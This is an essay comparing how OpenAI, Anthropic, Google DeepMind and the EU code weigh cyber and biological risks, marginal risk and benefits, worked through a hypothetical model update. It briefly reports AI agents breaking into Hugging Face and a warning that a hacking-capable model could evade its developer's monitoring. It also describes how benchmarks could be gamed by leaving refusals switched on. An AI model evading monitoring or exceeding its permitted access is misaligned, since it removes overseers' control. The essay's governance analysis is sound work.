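These rules may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. Meanwhile, OpenAI applied the existing Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, no matter how safe the model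 is in other domains.

#### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic does protect its models against use in hacking, for example with Fable 5's classifiers. However, the hypothetical update's increase in cyber risk would not trigger a threshold, so the developer would not need to offset it under this policy.

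For each threat the policy covers, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards, so more refusals can offset more knowledge of biology. It also gives an overall assessment. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a separate argument and conclusion for misalignment, so good results on biological weapons can't make up for a gap in that argument.

The threshold for automated research also allows an offset. One way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. This makes sense if the danger comes from the overall pace, but it is less reassuring if the other factors, such as a shortage of computer chips, could suddenly disappear.

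In November, Anthropic announced in a share-offering document that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the announcement concerned the company's research as a whole, while the earlier judgement concerned a single model.

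#### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels for misuse needs an adequate safety case before general release. The safety case has to cover how well the safeguards work and how likely and harmful misuse would be. Capability and safeguards are again judged together, but a strong safety case on biology does not make up for a missing one on cyberattacks.

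### Marginal risk

A developer can also argue that its model adds little to what people can already do. Marginal risk is

harm in a world with the model − harm in a world without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison central to the debate about published weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted anyone who claimed that open models were dangerous to identify a specific threat, establish the existing risk and how well existing defences worked, and then give evidence of the added risk. They also wanted an assessment of how easily society could defend against the added risk, and a statement of the remaining uncertainties. Most of the studies they reviewed had not done all of this.

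The method in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" does not always favour release. The paper assessed the cyber risk added by open models as low at the time, but the added risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable. It compared the models with everything else available, including search engines and ordinary software, whereas developers' frameworks focus more narrowly on rival AI models.

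#### OpenAI's clause

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may adjust its safeguards in a capability category if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

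Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions are stricter than simply allowing OpenAI to match a rival, but they still allow it to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of attempted cyberattacks and a rival blocks 90 per cent. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 91 per cent, its safeguards would still be better than the rival's, but they would miss nine times as many attempts as before.

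OpenAI could argue that these attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model. In the hypothetical update, if 90% of the expected $600 million in damage would happen anyway, the marginal risk is $60 million. The share that would happen anyway is hard to estimate, and it would be lower if OpenAI's model were cheaper or better at hacking.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 5 per cent, the total risk rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although each could call its own contribution minor. The American nuclear regulator counts earlier changes to a plant for this reason, but no one keeps a similar tally for the AI industry.

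OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so a model can still meet the High threshold even if the previous year's models were almost as dangerous. OpenAI shifts the baseline to account for other companies' releases only when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

The clause appears to remain in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for California law and the EU code, but it described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The rewrite could keep, tighten or remove the clause.

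#### What Anthropic says about competitors

Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may become more dangerous. It has therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

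Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances if it has, or will soon have, a model beyond its automated-research threshold. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor beyond the threshold can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their "overall risk reduction posture".

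The commitment to match competitors is the closest thing to GAME in these frameworks. The competitors are the reference system, and the word "overall" could let Anthropic offset weaker security with better monitoring. But Anthropic would have to make the comparison largely from outside, and a rival is unlikely to reveal how well it protects its weights.

Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release is likely to be greatest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause then but does not promise one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he credits it for admitting the change in advance.

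The policy makes a marginal-risk argument harder to hide. If Anthropic relies on one when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this reporting as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk too high.

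### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers who sign its safety chapter treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a particular risk. They can then skip some work on that risk, including the outside evaluation the code normally requires.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable. A developer can normally meet the knowledge condition by using one of its own older models as the reference.

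The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- On relevant up-to-date benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.
- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies, safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably increase the risk.

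The hypothetical update fails for cyberattacks because its benchmark scores would be higher and expected damage has risen by half. It could also fail the condition on new routes to harm if it can carry out a whole attack where the old model could only answer questions. For biological misuse, it could qualify because it has less useful knowledge and refuses more often. The developer would still need to do a full evaluation of cyber risk.

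If the developer had instead cut harmful answers to a tenth of their old level, expected cyber damage would fall to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of its old level, or $120 million. The new model would be safer by this estimate, but its higher scores on cyber benchmarks should still disqualify it. The code therefore doesn't let stronger refusals replace the capability comparison, even when they more than offset the added knowledge.

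A developer might try to avoid this by running the benchmarks with refusals switched on. If the new model solves 70 per cent of hacking tasks when it tries but refuses half of them, it scores 35 per cent, and an old model that solved 40 per cent and never refused would look more dangerous. The condition on known differences should prevent this, because the developer knows the new model's underlying ability and can foresee that someone may get past the refusals.

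This strictness is reasonable because failing the comparison only requires the developer to do the full assessment and does not block a release. Outside testers are also most useful when a model's safety depends on refusals that might not hold.

The full assessment does allow a company to consider capability and safeguards together. Like Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the code requires both each identified risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company follows the code, has separate tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, and takes a more tentative approach to harmful manipulation. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For the invented update, one such condition would be a published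 jailbreak that works for most hacking requests.

### Benefits that outweigh the remaining risk

Anthropic's policy also requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and if so why. This resembles the weighing of medical benefits under ISO 14971, but it is different from an offset. An offset compares the new model's harm with the old model's, whereas a benefit test compares it with something people want:

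harm from the new model ≤ benefits of the new model

The benefits might include faster medical research or cheaper software. Because there is no reference system, harm can rise a long way before the model fails. Suppose the new model is worth $5 billion a year to its users and, for the moment, each death counts as $20 million. The model passes because its total harm is $660 million, and it would still pass if cyber damage rose from $600 million to $4.9 billion.

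The result also depends on whether the developer assesses the whole model or only the update. If the old model already provided $4.99 billion in benefits, the update adds only $10 million. The update also causes $200 million more cyber damage and prevents deaths valued at $180 million, at $20 million per death, so it adds $20 million in net harm. That exceeds the added benefits, even though the updated model's total benefits still outweigh its total harm. A developer who can keep offering the old model should therefore compare the added benefits with the added harm.

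Some effects could count as either an offset or a benefit. Helping a hospital fix a software flaw reduces cyber harm and belongs in an offset, while helping it schedule operations is a benefit. A developer who counted the repaired flaw as both would exaggerate the case for releasing the model.

The people who benefit are also often not the people at risk. A company that writes software more cheaply gains from the update, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. The objection to risk transfer is stronger here than for an offset, because those who benefit may gain money or convenience instead of safety.

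When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it considers how advancing the frontier helps its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. This benefit is especially uncertain. A leading developer may well do more useful safety research than one that has fallen behind, but nearly any release could be defended this way, and outsiders can't easily check how much a particular model contributes.

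OpenAI's 2025 framework gives benefits a smaller formal role. The leaders who judge its safeguards consider capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. Benefits are not on that list, although OpenAI describes unlocking them as one of the framework's aims.

### Verdicts on the invented update

| Rule | What decides the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
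| Capability thresholds | OpenAI: whether cyber safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic: no cyber threshold | Release possible at OpenAI with sufficient cyber safeguards; no new threshold triggered at Anthropic |
| Marginal-risk clauses | Whether rivals offer the same capability with weaker safeguards | No change without such a rival; weaker cyber safeguards possible with one |
| EU comparison | Each risk separately | Fails for cyberattacks, could qualify for biological misuse |
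| Benefit weighing | Whether benefits justify the remaining risk | Passes if the developer counts the whole model's benefits, may fail if it counts only the update's |

None of the four rules gives the developer direct credit for the nine deaths prevented when it decides whether the cyber risk is acceptable. The lower biological risk could make the overall assessment more favourable, but neither Anthropic's policy nor the EU code has a formula for combining the two risks.

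### A single total across domains

A total would show such gains. If separate rules led the developer to keep the old model, expected deaths from biological misuse would stay at 12 a year instead of falling to 3. A total would also show small increases that thresholds miss. A model could become 20 per cent more dangerous in every domain without crossing any threshold.

Developers already choose between domains when they decide what their safety staff should work on. Suppose a team could spend a month reducing either expected cyber damage by $30 million or expected deaths from biological hazards by one. The team has to decide which matters more, and a stated exchange rate would let outsiders examine that decision.

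There is no agreed exchange rate between deaths and financial damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which implies roughly $100 million per death if the two are treated as equivalent. OpenAI's later document for regulators uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million. OpenAI did not intend either definition as an exchange rate, but the fivefold difference is enough to reverse a judgment about whether reducing one hazard offsets increasing another.

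| Value of one death | Total harm, old model | Total harm, new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $640 million | $660 million | fails |
| $100 million | $1.6 billion | $900 million | passes |

The estimates are even less certain than the exchange rate. At $20 million per death, the estimated fall in biological deaths is worth $180 million, slightly less than the $200 million rise in cyber damage. If that estimate is ten times too high, the actual fall is worth $18 million, and if it is ten times too low, $1.8 billion. Whether total harm rises or falls therefore depends on the change in biological deaths, which developers are least able to measure.

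A sum is also accurate only if the domains don't affect each other. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability and enough autonomy could evade the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control of all other risks. In a related incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that isolating highly capable models during training is not enough by itself. In the invented update, better hacking could make the biological safeguards less reliable, and the estimate of three deaths would then be too low.

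Because of these problems, a favorable total should not excuse an unacceptable risk in one domain. A total could still be useful as an extra check if it is calculated for a range of exchange rates and its uncertainty is shown. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this by combining separate assessments with an overall one. However, Mowshowitz notes that the policy's central standard, a "strong argument", is so flexible that it depends on trust in the company.

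Comparing only the old and new models' totals can also miss a better option. If the developer kept the new refusals and the filtered biology data but left out the cyber improvement, expected cyber damage would fall to $200 million and biological deaths to 3. That version is better than both models at any exchange rate. If it is too hard to build, the developer could give the full cyber capability only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.
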